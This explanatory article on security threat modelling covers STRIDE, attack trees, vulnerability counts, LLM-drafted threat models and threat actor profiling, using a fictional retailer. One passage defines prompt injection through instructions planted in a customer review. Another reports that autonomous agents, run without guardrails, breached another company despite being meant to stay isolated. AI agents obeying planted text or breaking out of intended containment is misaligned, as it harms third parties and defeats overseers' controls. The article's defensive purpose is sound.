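# Threat modelling for AI security: describing attackers and ranking risks

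## What is a threat model, and why do security teams rank risks?

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation protects, who might attack it, by what routes, and under what assumptions. Engineers write one while they design a product, and security teams keep one for systems already in use. Both need one because they cannot fix or test everything and must decide what to work on next. The method began with ordinary software, as did most of the data behind it (lists of known flaws, traces of past break-ins, and counts of the flaws attackers have used). Companies now run AI systems alongside that software, and attackers have AI systems too. Only some of the older method carries over to AI systems without trouble.

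An online retailer might keep its customers' names, addresses and orders in a database. The database is an *asset*, something of value that the retailer wants to protect. A *threat* is a harmful event that could happen to an asset, such as someone copying the customer records and selling them. A *threat actor* is a person, group or system that could carry out an attack, such as a criminal gang or a customer-service clerk with a grudge.

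Now suppose that the code for the shop's search box contains a common mistake. It pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types a fragment of database language instead of "teapot" can retrieve every customer's details. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that an attacker can use. The crafted text, or a small program that sends it, is an *exploit*, and *exploitation* is the use of the vulnerability in an attack. A vulnerability can remain in the code for ten years without anyone exploiting it.

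The search box is part of the *attack surface*, which is all the places where an attacker can try something. The login page, the staff's inboxes, the suppliers' portal and the customer-service telephone line are also part of it. The search box also lies on a *trust boundary*, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. A stranger's text goes in and a database command comes out, so a check belongs there.

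*Likelihood* is how probable the harmful event is over some period, *impact* is how much harm it would do, and *risk* combines the two. Vandals may well deface a product page this year, which would take an afternoon to fix. A theft of the whole database is less likely but could bring fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A security team needs to consider both likelihood and impact to judge which risk is greater.

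### Four questions

In 2020, fifteen practitioners wrote the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a short statement of what the practice is for, organised around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" According to a course text from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the answer includes the users, components, data and trust boundaries. For the retailer, that means a diagram showing the search box, the database and the trust boundary between them. The second question, "What can go wrong?", produces a list of threats. Engineers can build this list with aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, and attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into smaller steps.

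The next question, "What are we going to do about it?", requires a decision on each threat. The retailer can fix the search box, limit the queries the web server can run on the database, or openly accept the risk. The practitioners warn against what they call "admiration for the problem", which is analysis that never leads to a remedy. Finally, they ask whether they did "a good enough job", and they expect to ask this again whenever the system changes.

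Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, had introduced the questions earlier in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) words the last question slightly differently, asking only whether the job was good. "Good enough" seems the more realistic standard, because teams always stop before they have covered every threat.

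Anyone who calls a system secure has some attacker in mind, whether or not they have written it down. Suppose the retailer's web team reports that the shop is secure. The team is thinking of a stranger on the internet without an account, and it is right about that attacker because it has repaired the search box and kept the software up to date. The customer-service team also reports that the shop is secure, but it is thinking of a caller who impersonates a customer, and its clerks always ask for an order number before they change an address. Neither team has considered a clerk who logs in with a valid password and exports the entire customer table, which the software allows every clerk to do. Management receives two reports that the shop is secure, although nobody is responsible for protecting the shortest route to the database.

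Both teams told the truth under their own assumptions, but their mistake was not stating those assumptions. If each team had written one line naming its attacker, a colleague could have noticed within minutes that the clerk was missing.

### The same term in machine-learning papers

Machine learning researchers use "threat model" more narrowly, to mean a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers in a particular experiment. For example, researchers studying an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, might assume an attacker who wants it to mistake a stop sign for something else, has a full copy of the model, and can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Having a full copy is called white-box access; with black-box access, the attacker can only send pictures and read the answers. In symbols, the attacker looks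 for a change δ to the picture x such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong and no entry of δ is larger than 8 in absolute value.

This precision lets two laboratories compare their defences, because both attack under the same rules. But the statement leaves out most of what a security engineer would want to know, such as who would bother to carry out the attack, whether putting a sticker on the sign would be easier, and who can log in to the server that holds the model. A defence can work perfectly under the paper's rules and still be of little use to the company that installs it. The engineer's threat model covers the whole system, and the researcher's is one entry in it, about one attacker and one component.

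### Why teams cannot avoid ranking

Deciding what to do about each threat is hard because there are so many. The public list of flaws in widely used software is very long. An authorised body, typically the product's maker or a security research organisation, gives each flaw on it a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), such as CVE-2026-1731. The monthly totals in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built on the official records, add up to about 100,900 CVEs from the start of 2026 to 21 November, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025.

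Other counts differ by a few per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU a day later. All of them exceed the forecasts. In June the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams, expected about 66,000 for the year (Help Net Security, *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, 2026), and the running total passed that number in September. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the rise to AI tools that search code for flaws, though some of it comes from cataloguers filling in old records.

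Attackers use very few of these flaws. How few depends on who is counting:

| Who counted | What they counted | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Google's threat intelligence team | CVEs disclosed in January–August 2026 that it observed in attacks | 0.23% |
| Microsoft | Flaws disclosed since 1999 with a link to real attacks, about 2,000 of nearly 383,000 | about 0.5% |
| VulnCheck | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, 495 in all, against CVEs published | 1.4% |
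| EPSS, a system that forecasts exploitation | All published CVEs ever observed in attacks | about 5% |

The Google figure comes from Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the Microsoft figure from Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, the highest figure from a vendor's blog, Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, and the remaining row from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Much of the twentyfold spread has simple causes. Each organisation counts only the attacks it can see or read about. A flaw made public in 2010 has also had many more years to attract an attacker than one made public in August. VulnCheck counts flaws by the date of the first evidence of exploitation, so its count can include flaws from earlier years.

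The maintainers of Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, do not calculate the percentage of published flaws that are exploited, because the total is growing partly as a result of more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers. A fall in that percentage is therefore weak evidence that the world is getting safer. Even so, most CVEs have no recorded attack. Applied to this year's CVEs, the lowest rate gives roughly 230 exploited flaws and the highest roughly 5,000, or about one CVE in twenty.

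Staff time has not grown to match. The US standards institute NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add severity scores and product lists to CVEs. They processed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. In April, NIST (2026) announced that they would add these details only to CVEs that meet set criteria. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

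Patching is even slower inside a company, because every fix changes a running system. A careful team tries an update on unimportant machines before installing it on the checkout system. Microsoft's data, which Cybernews also reports, show a median of about two weeks to patch Windows workstations and more than a month for Windows servers. Some owners hardly patch at all. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked who installed the fix for a serious flaw in PHP, a language behind many websites, after its release in October 2026. Within two days, 95.6% of sites showed a fixed version where a hosting company handled the patching, compared with 12.5% where each server's owner had to do it. Two weeks later, the share for owners had risen only to 22.7%. Overload can't fully explain the delay, since many of the unpatched servers were already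 several versions behind before the flaw came out.

The headline totals exaggerate the burden. One update can close hundreds of CVEs, and the retailer can ignore flaws in products it doesn't run. Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026) puts the rise in CVEs at 114% over 2025, but the rise in patches in one large vendor's catalogue at only 22%. Even that smaller rise means more work for the same people.

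A team in this position ranks flaws whether it means to or not. If it installs updates in the order they arrive, it has ranked them by date, which is a poor guide to danger. Severity labels don't shorten the list enough either, since Epoch AI's table rates about 51,500 of this year's CVEs, just over half, as High or Critical. Evidence of attacks shortens it much more. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in one batch in October, and that only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the catalog that year by then. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises teams to patch those 26 first. That is a sensible start, but the catalog lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, which is too late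 to protect the first victims. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues for weighing exposure and business impact as well.

The public list also leaves out some of the risks the retailer has to rank. The flaw in its search box will never get a CVE because nobody else runs that code, and the clerk with the export button isn't a software flaw. The retailer can use the CVE list to learn which of its bought-in parts have known faults, but it needs the threat model to see which of those faults lie on a route to the customer database, and which routes involve no known fault.

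### What "AI security risk" covers

A risk ranking goes wrong if the people making it mean different things by the same entry. This can easily happen with "AI security risk", which covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and harmful actions that AI agents take without anyone telling them to. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code.

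An attack on an AI system either targets the AI itself or uses it to reach something else. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysts counted over 1,500 vulnerabilities disclosed in AI-related software during the first eight months of 2026. Half of them were in frameworks for building and coordinating agents. Attackers exploit some of these vulnerabilities through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. For example, if the retailer's shopping assistant reads customer reviews, an attacker can put instructions in a review.

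Attackers can use AI against a target that contains no AI. A gang that asks a language model to write the exploit for the retailer's search box is still attacking an ordinary database through an ordinary mistake. Google has reported the first case it knows of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that the software's maker has not yet fixed) that it believes the attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. Microsoft (2026) describes AI as "both a tool and a target for attackers", which covers these two subjects but not the third.

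An AI system can cause harm that nobody ordered, without an outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its autonomous agents had breached Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI had run the models without their usual safety guardrails because it intended them to stay inside an isolated environment for security tests, according to Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026). Threat models exist to record assumptions like this isolation, which failed.

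Which of these subjects a case belongs to depends on who, if anyone, gave the instruction. An agent that leaks customer data after reading a poisoned review belongs with attacks on AI systems because an outsider instructed it, even though it looks as if it acted on its own. The distinction also determines what evidence a team can use for its ranking. With attacks on AI systems, the vulnerabilities are new and there is little evidence of past attacks. Google could confirm exploitation for only a handful of the flaws it counted. When attackers use AI against ordinary software, the retailer can keep its old list of vulnerabilities but has to revise the likelihoods. When an agent does harm unprompted, there is no attacker to study, so a team has to estimate the likelihood from tests and the few incidents that companies have disclosed.

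## How is a threat model built, step by step?

The retailer with the faulty search box can serve as a worked example. The company is invented, as are all the probabilities and prices given for it below. Customers use its web shop to search, log in and place orders. The shop uses an order database and an outside payment service that charges customers' cards. Clerks log in to a back-office program with staff accounts to look up orders and correct addresses.

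### Drawing the system

Most teams start with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of where data enters a system, where it goes and where it stays. It uses four kinds of element. *External entities* are the people and outside systems that exchange data with the retailer's programs: customers, clerks and the payment service. *Processes* are the programs, here the web shop and the back office. *Data stores* hold the data, here in the order database and the list of staff accounts. *Data flows* are the arrows that connect the other three.

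Customers send searches and orders to the web shop, which reads and writes the order database. The shop also sends payment requests to the payment service and gets confirmations back. Clerks send their logins and queries to the back office, which checks each login against the staff accounts and then reads and writes the same order database. If a request and its answer count as one flow, there are thirteen elements, six of which are flows.

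The team then draws a line across every flow where it sees a trust boundary. One line goes between the customers and the web shop, because anyone on the internet can send the shop anything. Another goes between the clerks' computers and the back office. A third separates the shop from the order database, and the flaw in the search box lets strangers cross it. The fourth, between the payment service and the shop, is easier to overlook. The payment service sends the shop a message when a customer has paid, and if the shop accepts any message in the right format, a customer can forge one and get a teapot without paying.

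The team trusts its clerks, so it draws no line between the back office and the order database. That is where the clerk with the grudge exports the customer table. The drawing doesn't prevent this, but it lets a colleague point to the missing line and ask about it.

### Applying STRIDE to one flow

With the diagram finished, the team needs a way to think of threats. Shostack, in *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, credits STRIDE to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, who created it in 1999, when they worked at Microsoft. The name comes from the initials of six categories of threat. The flow that carries a customer's order to the web shop gives an example of each:

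| Category | Meaning | Example on the order flow |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another person or program | A thief logs in with a customer's stolen password and places an order |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | A buyer alters the price in the order from $80 to $8 before it reaches the shop |
| Repudiation | Someone can deny an action | A customer denies having placed an order, and the shop has no log to check |
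| Information disclosure | Someone reads data they have no right to see | A stranger on the same café network reads the delivery address from an unencrypted order |
| Denial of service | Legitimate users can't use something | Thousands of fake orders keep real customers out of the checkout |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have | A database command typed into the delivery note runs with the shop's own rights |

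Strictly speaking, only half of these threats apply to the flow itself. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen give the usual rule in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Data flows and data stores can suffer tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation, and processes are open to all six categories. So in the table, the spoofing and repudiation threats apply to the customer at one end of the flow, and the elevation of privilege threat applies to the web shop at the other.

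Under this rule, even the retailer's small diagram produces 42 combinations of element and category: 6 for the external entities, 12 for the processes, 6 for the stores and 18 for the flows. For each combination, the analyst goes through a checklist of more specific threats, arranged as twelve branching trees in the method's reference book, and decides which apply based on the assumptions the team wrote down with the diagram. For example, a weakness in an encryption protocol is irrelevant on an unencrypted link.

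Analysts may treat similar elements as one to keep the work manageable. If they have described eavesdropping on one data flow, they need not describe it again for similar flows. This is safe only when the elements are alike. The retailer's payment confirmations and its clerks' queries are both data flows, but the retailer loses a teapot to a forged confirmation and could lose the database to a forged query.

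### Attack trees and their arithmetic

STRIDE produces a list of separate threats, but a break-in often takes several steps. An attack tree shows how those steps combine. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then splits each of those into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one of the steps below an OR node, but all of the steps below an AND node. In the paper's first example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange in advance for a faulty installation. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires both listening to the owner and getting the owner to say the numbers aloud.

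For the retailer, the goal is to read the order database, and the tree has two routes:

- **Route one:** exploit a flaw in the web shop. Probability 0.10, cost to the attacker $5,000.
- **Route two:** log in as a clerk, which takes two steps.
  - Steal a clerk's password. Probability 0.30, cost $500.
  - AND defeat the second factor, the one-time code that the back office demands after the password. Probability 0.20, cost $2,000.

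Each probability is the chance that an attacker who tries the step succeeds. At the AND node, the probabilities multiply and the costs add, so route two has a probability of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 and a cost of $2,500. At the top, an attacker who tries both routes fails only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846. The probability that the attacker reads the database is therefore 1 − 0.846 = 0.154. Schneier's rule for the cost of an OR node is to take the cheapest option, which is $2,500 here.

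The cheapest route is therefore not the most likely to succeed. An attacker who wants this particular database, and has the money, would do better with the web flaw. A gang that tries hundreds of shops cares more about the cost per success, so it would do better with route two, even though that route works less often. The web flaw costs $5,000 / 0.10 = $50,000 per success. On route two, the gang pays for the second step only after it has a password, so an average attempt costs $500 + 0.30 × $2,000 = $1,100, and a success costs about $18,300.

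Schneier similarly argues that an attack tree is of little use without knowledge of the attackers, because they differ in skill, access, money and willingness to go to jail. For example, the disloyal clerk already has a password and a second factor, so both steps on route two have a probability of 1 and cost the clerk nothing.

The tree also lets the team compare remedies before paying for them. Removing the web flaw would leave only route two, which has a probability of 0.06. Replacing the one-time codes with something harder to steal might cut the probability of that step from 0.20 to 0.02. Route two would then have a probability of 0.006, but the web flaw would remain, so the total would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.994, or about 0.105. On these numbers the team should fix the web flaw first, unless that costs far more than replacing the codes.

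That conclusion depends on the guess of 0.10 for the web flaw. If the true figure were below about 0.054, roughly half the guess, the stronger second factor would be the better choice. Schneier expected the values in a tree to come from painstaking research, but a retailer is unlikely to have good data on how often attackers succeed against its own code. A team that has to guess should at least work out how wrong the guess can be before the decision changes.

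The multiplication also assumes independence, which means that success at one step doesn't alter the odds at another. This is doubtful for route two, because a fake login page can ask a clerk for the password and the one-time code together, so an attacker who gets one gets both. If the figures stay at 0.30 and 0.20 but everyone who defeats the second factor also has the password, route two has a probability of 0.20, more than three times the earlier figure, and the total rises to 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28. This reverses the order of the remedies, since removing the web flaw leaves a total of 0.20, while the stronger second factor leaves at most 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.118.

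A link between the two routes causes a smaller error in the total. If the same skilled attackers tend to succeed at both, their successes overlap and the total falls below 0.154, though never below 0.10. If no attacker succeeds at both, the total is 0.16.

The arithmetic also can't account for how attackers respond to repairs. Engineers use very similar trees to study how machines fail, but replacing a valve doesn't make a pump break more often. When the web flaw is fixed, however, some of the people who would have used it will try passwords instead. The figure of 0.06 is a chance per attacker, and the number of attackers on that route may grow. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, raising the bribe needed to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises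 only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him.

### Starting from the system, the attacker or the asset

STRIDE starts from a diagram of the system. The analyst goes through everything in it, whether or not anyone has ever attacked such a thing, which makes the method very useful for code that only one company runs. But STRIDE doesn't help the analyst decide who would want to attack, and the analyst can easily miss whatever the diagram leaves out. The diagram above omits the retailer's telephone line, so nobody will apply "spoofing" to a caller who pretends to be a customer.

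Going through a diagram element by element is also slow, as a practitioner named Dhillon complained, according to Scandariato and colleagues. He preferred to label each element with its technology and look for 35 known patterns, such as a program with a web interface, each with its own likely threats. Dhillon claimed, from 30 industrial projects, that this found threats as well as STRIDE did and in less time, but he gave no measurements.

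Other teams start with the attacker. In the seven steps of PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, a team links the company's business objectives to its technical requirements, then identifies, lists and scores threats from an attacker's point of view. A simpler option is an attack library, a ready-made list of things attackers do. One example is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques seen in real attacks. For cars, UN Regulation 155 lists 69 attack routes that a risk assessment must cover. The retailer could combine a library with a profile of the gangs that rob online shops, and would immediately identify stolen passwords as a threat.

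A library of known attacks misses anything that attackers have not yet done or that nobody has recorded. *GARAGE* (2026), a study of software that drafts attack routes for cars from a store of known cases, acknowledges that a truly new kind of attack may have nothing comparable in the store. Even for a known attack, such as typing database commands into web forms, somebody still has to notice that the retailer's search box passes those commands to the database.

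A team can also begin with its assets. OCTAVE, which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute introduced in 2003, takes this approach to the risks of a whole organisation. The retailer would put the order database at the top of its list, which should stop the team from spending a week on the product pages. The weakness is that attackers pass through things their victims don't value. The list of staff accounts earns the retailer nothing and would probably rank near the bottom, yet route two passes through it. An intruder may also want something the retailer never thought of as an asset, such as a checkout page for testing stolen cards.

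Some evidence suggests that thinking about risk early helps. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk from the start and one that leaves it until the end. People using the risk-first technique found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether each attack was feasible. The others found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. The researchers found no difference in overall productivity or in how soon the high-priority threats turned up. For a small team that can fix only a few things, finding more high-priority threats seems the more useful result. This isn't a reason to skip the diagram, since the team has to list a threat before it can prioritise it.

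### How good are the results?

It is hard to say whether a threat model is complete, because nobody has the full list of threats to a real system. In a study by Scandariato and colleagues, two of the researchers dealt with this by deciding beforehand which threats in STRIDE's checklists applied to an online publishing system for newspapers. They then marked students' reports against that list. The study involved 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part, 41 of them worked in ten teams to apply STRIDE to the system. The teams had 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour laboratory session and about ten days to finish at home.

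The teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour, or 0.9 including the time spent writing them up. Their *precision*, the share of reported threats that are correct, averaged 0.81. Their *recall*, the share of applicable threats that a team finds, averaged only 0.36. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 correct threats and missed 2, but also reported 15 incorrect ones, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours did not find more.

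The students rated every step as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers suspected that they didn't realize how many threats they had missed. Teams that found the search for threats harder tended to do better at it. The students missed the most threats in the denial of service category, perhaps because its checklist is so long. In the repudiation category, they made about as many mistakes as correct findings.

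In the third year, 16 other students analysed a version of the system with logins and access rules, and drew much larger diagrams. Precision (0.76) and recall (0.31) were much as before, but the rate fell to 0.5 correct threats per hour. With only four teams, the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of the fall.

These figures need some caution, partly because the participants were students, although their three long lectures gave them more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who had two hours at most by the company's account. The marking also counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry on the checklist, so a team could lose marks for an original idea, and a danger missing from the checklist could not count as overlooked. Recall against everything that could go wrong might be even lower.

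The exercise still improved the students' designs somewhat. Before using STRIDE, the four third-year teams had to write down the system's requirements for logins and access rights, and all of them assumed that some kind of login existed. Afterwards, they asked for strong passwords, sessions that expire, and monitoring of suspicious login attempts. This is a loose comparison of four teams, but it suggests that an incomplete threat model can still be useful.

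Changing the technique has made less difference than one might hope. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared checking each element of a diagram with checking each interaction between elements. It found no significant difference in precision or productivity, and both groups again found fewer repudiation and elevation of privilege threats than other kinds. Scandariato and colleagues describe an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre with 63 students, in which attack trees seemed to produce more threats than written stories of misuse, but the experiment didn't check whether the extra threats were correct.

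Data-flow diagrams may matter less than textbooks imply, at least for checking whether threats are real. In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 98 students in two countries a list that mixed real threats with fabricated ones. Students who already had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages, did no better at telling the two apart when they also had a data-flow diagram, although they thought it was more useful. The experiment didn't test whether data-flow diagrams help people find threats, so it is not a reason to stop drawing them.

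Much of this evidence comes from classrooms. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, note that few studies look at threat modelling in working organisations. Those that do have found many obstacles. For example, *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) mentions a case study of five software projects in one company that identified 21 challenges.

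### Drafts by language models

People miss many threats, so researchers have tried language models, which can draft a list in minutes, but early results were discouraging. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) had six tools produce 56 threat models for two systems that identify people by their bodily features, then compared them with the work of human novices and experts. The tools' threats resembled the human ones to some degree, but overall performance was low, and it was worst on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports more favourable results for three models (o1, o3 and Sonnet) on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but their work was less deep and less reliable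 than that of experts.

Both tests depend on what the people who wrote the reference lists happened to think of. Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* by using two applications deliberately built with known flaws for training. They counted how many of those flaws a threat model would have warned about. They compared their own tool, ThreMoLIA, which runs on the language model GPT-5, with Microsoft's conventional threat modelling tool, which works from diagrams and fixed rules.

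ThreMoLIA covered 65 of 70 known flaws, against 39 for Microsoft's tool. The gap was widest in a mock bank's AI customer support, where Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws and the best ThreMoLIA runs covered them all. But the total of 65 overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage, because the bank result combines two runs that also had extra project documents. With only the diagram and description, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's 63 flaws and all seven in the other application. Its total was then 53 of 70, or 76%, compared with 56% for Microsoft's tool.

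The bigger problem is that Adamov and colleagues counted hits but not false alarms, on the grounds that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw. That reasoning has some merit, since threat modelling is meant to look beyond existing flaws. But a tool that lists enough threats will cover nearly everything, and someone has to read the list. A reader can cope with mistakes at the students' rate, but without a count of false alarms, nobody can tell whether ThreMoLIA saves a security team time or adds to its work.

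*GARAGE* reports 320 trials of its software on four well-documented attacks on cars. 76.9% of the attack graphs the software drafted (diagrams of linked attack steps, much like attack trees) contained at least one invented element. The rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 52.5% with GPT 5.2 to 95.0% with Qwen3-Coder. Trials averaged 1.74 invented elements. An expert could probably strike these out fairly quickly, but one who didn't check would be planning against attacks on parts that the car may not have.

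*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a set of cooperating AI agents that draft whole attack trees, but it does not measure how often the agents invent details. Other language models scored the output. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the first panel on 97.6% of the graded judgments. This agreement is good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because language models may miss the same errors.

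So a language model's draft seems most useful as a second list. The retailer's team could write its own list first, then ask a model for threats the team missed, and check each addition against the diagram. How well people can do that check is a separate question. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a plan to test whether a model's advice helps people tell real threats from bogus ones, starting with a pilot of 41 students. If the advice comes from the same kind of model that wrote the draft, it may confirm the draft's bogus threats.

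### What the finished document has to record

A threat model should state its assumptions, because a list of threats goes out of date quickly and a reader who doesn't know the assumptions behind it can't tell when that has happened. In the study by Scandariato and colleagues, one team assumed that the system had unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats from its list. Another assumed that the system shared its storage with others, which added threats of information disclosure. Both lists were reasonable, but someone who saw only the lists would think that one team had made a mistake. The retailer's assumptions would include "clerks use the back office honestly", which a manager might well want to discuss.

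Exclusions also need to be written down. The retailer might leave out the payment service's own computers, because it can't inspect them, and the telephone line, because another team looks after it. Writing down the second exclusion lets the customer-service team know that the telephone line is their responsibility.

Each threat needs enough detail for someone to act on it. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) observe that research on threat modelling tools has concentrated on the tools' features and neglected the reports that engineers work from. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti suggest that a good description should fit the system, explain why the threat matters, and identify the design flaw and a remedy. For example, "A customer can forge a payment confirmation, because the shop doesn't check who sent it; verify the sender's signature"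 meets these criteria, while "Tampering with a data flow" meets none of them. The team then has to rank the threats, and can use a scoring scheme such as DREAD to do so.

The document also needs an owner, a named person who decides which risks the retailer will accept and makes sure people carry out the remedies. A committee is a poor substitute because each member can assume another is reading the document. The owner should probably be the person responsible for the order database, since both the web team and the customer-service team can expose it.

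Finally, the owner should write down what will trigger a revision. The model should be revised at least yearly, but most triggers should be events: a new program that can reach the order database, a new supplier, a break-in at a similar shop, or a failed assumption. Schneier expected the values in an attack tree to change as attacks became easier and estimates improved, and the retailer's tree is quick to recalculate. For example, the 0.20 on route two would be wrong as soon as a criminal started selling a kit that captures one-time codes. A new shopping assistant would also change the diagram, adding a process with a flow to the order database and another from every customer review it reads. The team would then have to ask whether STRIDE's six categories are enough for it.

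## How are threat actor profiles built from intelligence and telemetry?

The best route into the retailer's order database depends on who is attacking, so the team needs *threat actor profiles* to judge which attackers to expect. A profile describes an actor's aims, skills, resources, access and habits, and how confident the team is in each. Some of the evidence comes from *telemetry*, the records systems keep of what happens on them, such as logs and alerts. The rest is *threat intelligence*, information about attackers that other people have collected and interpreted.

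A profile often starts from very little evidence. Suppose the fictional retailer's back-office log shows that a clerk's account exported 2,000 customer records at three in the morning. The log entry records the account name, time, network address and action, but not who was using the account. It could have been the clerk with the grudge or a thief with the clerk's password.

### Asking a question and collecting evidence

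Intelligence services work in a cycle. Someone with a decision to make sets a question, collectors gather material, analysts sort and interpret it, and the answer goes back to the person who asked, who usually then has another question. Different departments of one company can need different answers. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes a team leader at a bank whose security operations staff want technical traces of criminals and their methods, while its risk department asks whether those criminals have the "capability and intent to disrupt our business".

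Asking whether the people who took the records will come back, and by what route, is more useful to the retailer's team than asking who they are, because the team can act on the answer without identifying anybody.

The team starts with its own systems. Security software on the clerk's computer recorded a visit, two days earlier, to a page that imitated the back-office login, and the mail server still holds the message that led there. The team then types the password of a decoy staff account into the fake page. The account is a small *honeypot*, a decoy that nobody has an honest reason to use, so anyone who logs in with that password is probably connected to the theft. Finally, the team asks a group of online shops that share reports, and two members have seen the same fake page.

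Shared reports can reveal threats that existing services miss. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that pooled reports of malicious web domains. When the community listed domains related to COVID-19, existing abuse-detection services had identified only 25.1% of them, compared with 58.4% of all the domains on its blocklist. Sharing may be most valuable when attackers have just taken up a new theme.

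Analysts also need to record how much they trust each item. Many use the Admiralty code, which began in British naval intelligence and gives every report a letter and a number. The letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged). The number grades the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged). A report from a source that has usually been right might earn B2, while an anonymous forum post offering the retailer's records for sale might be F6.

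The code keeps the two grades separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and an unknown one can be right. A grade of 1 requires independent confirmation, so if both shops learned of the fake page from the same security company's newsletter, the retailer has only one source.

### Reconstructing an intrusion

The log entry shows only the end of the intrusion. To work backwards from it, many analysts use the Cyber Kill Chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, developed at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. It divides an intrusion into seven phases. They illustrated it with three attempts against their own company in March 2009, all of which used emails with malicious attachments:

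| Phase | What the intruder does | What the three attempts had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Chooses and researches targets | The first two reused harmless documents from an aerospace institute's website |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a backdoor into a file | All three used the same simple encryption method, the first two with the same key |
| Delivery | Sends the file | The first two came from one email account, the last two from one network address |
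| Exploitation | Runs code on the victim's computer, usually through a flaw | The first two used one flaw in Adobe's PDF software |
| Installation | Installs the backdoor | All three carried the same backdoor |
| Command and control | Directs the backdoor from a server | All three used the same server |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or damages data, or moves on to other machines | None got this far |

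The three emails looked quite different. The first two, sent a day apart, concerned an aerospace committee and a missile defence conference. The third arrived nearly three weeks later from a new sender to new recipients, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup". It exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. But the intruders had reused most of their other tools, so the defenders recognised and blocked the attempt.

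Hutchins and his co-authors therefore advise defenders who detect an intrusion late to reconstruct its earlier phases, so that they can stop the next attempt sooner. They also recommend working out what would have followed an intrusion that was blocked early. A team that deletes a malicious email without examining it may never learn about the new backdoor inside, and the next copy could arrive by another route.

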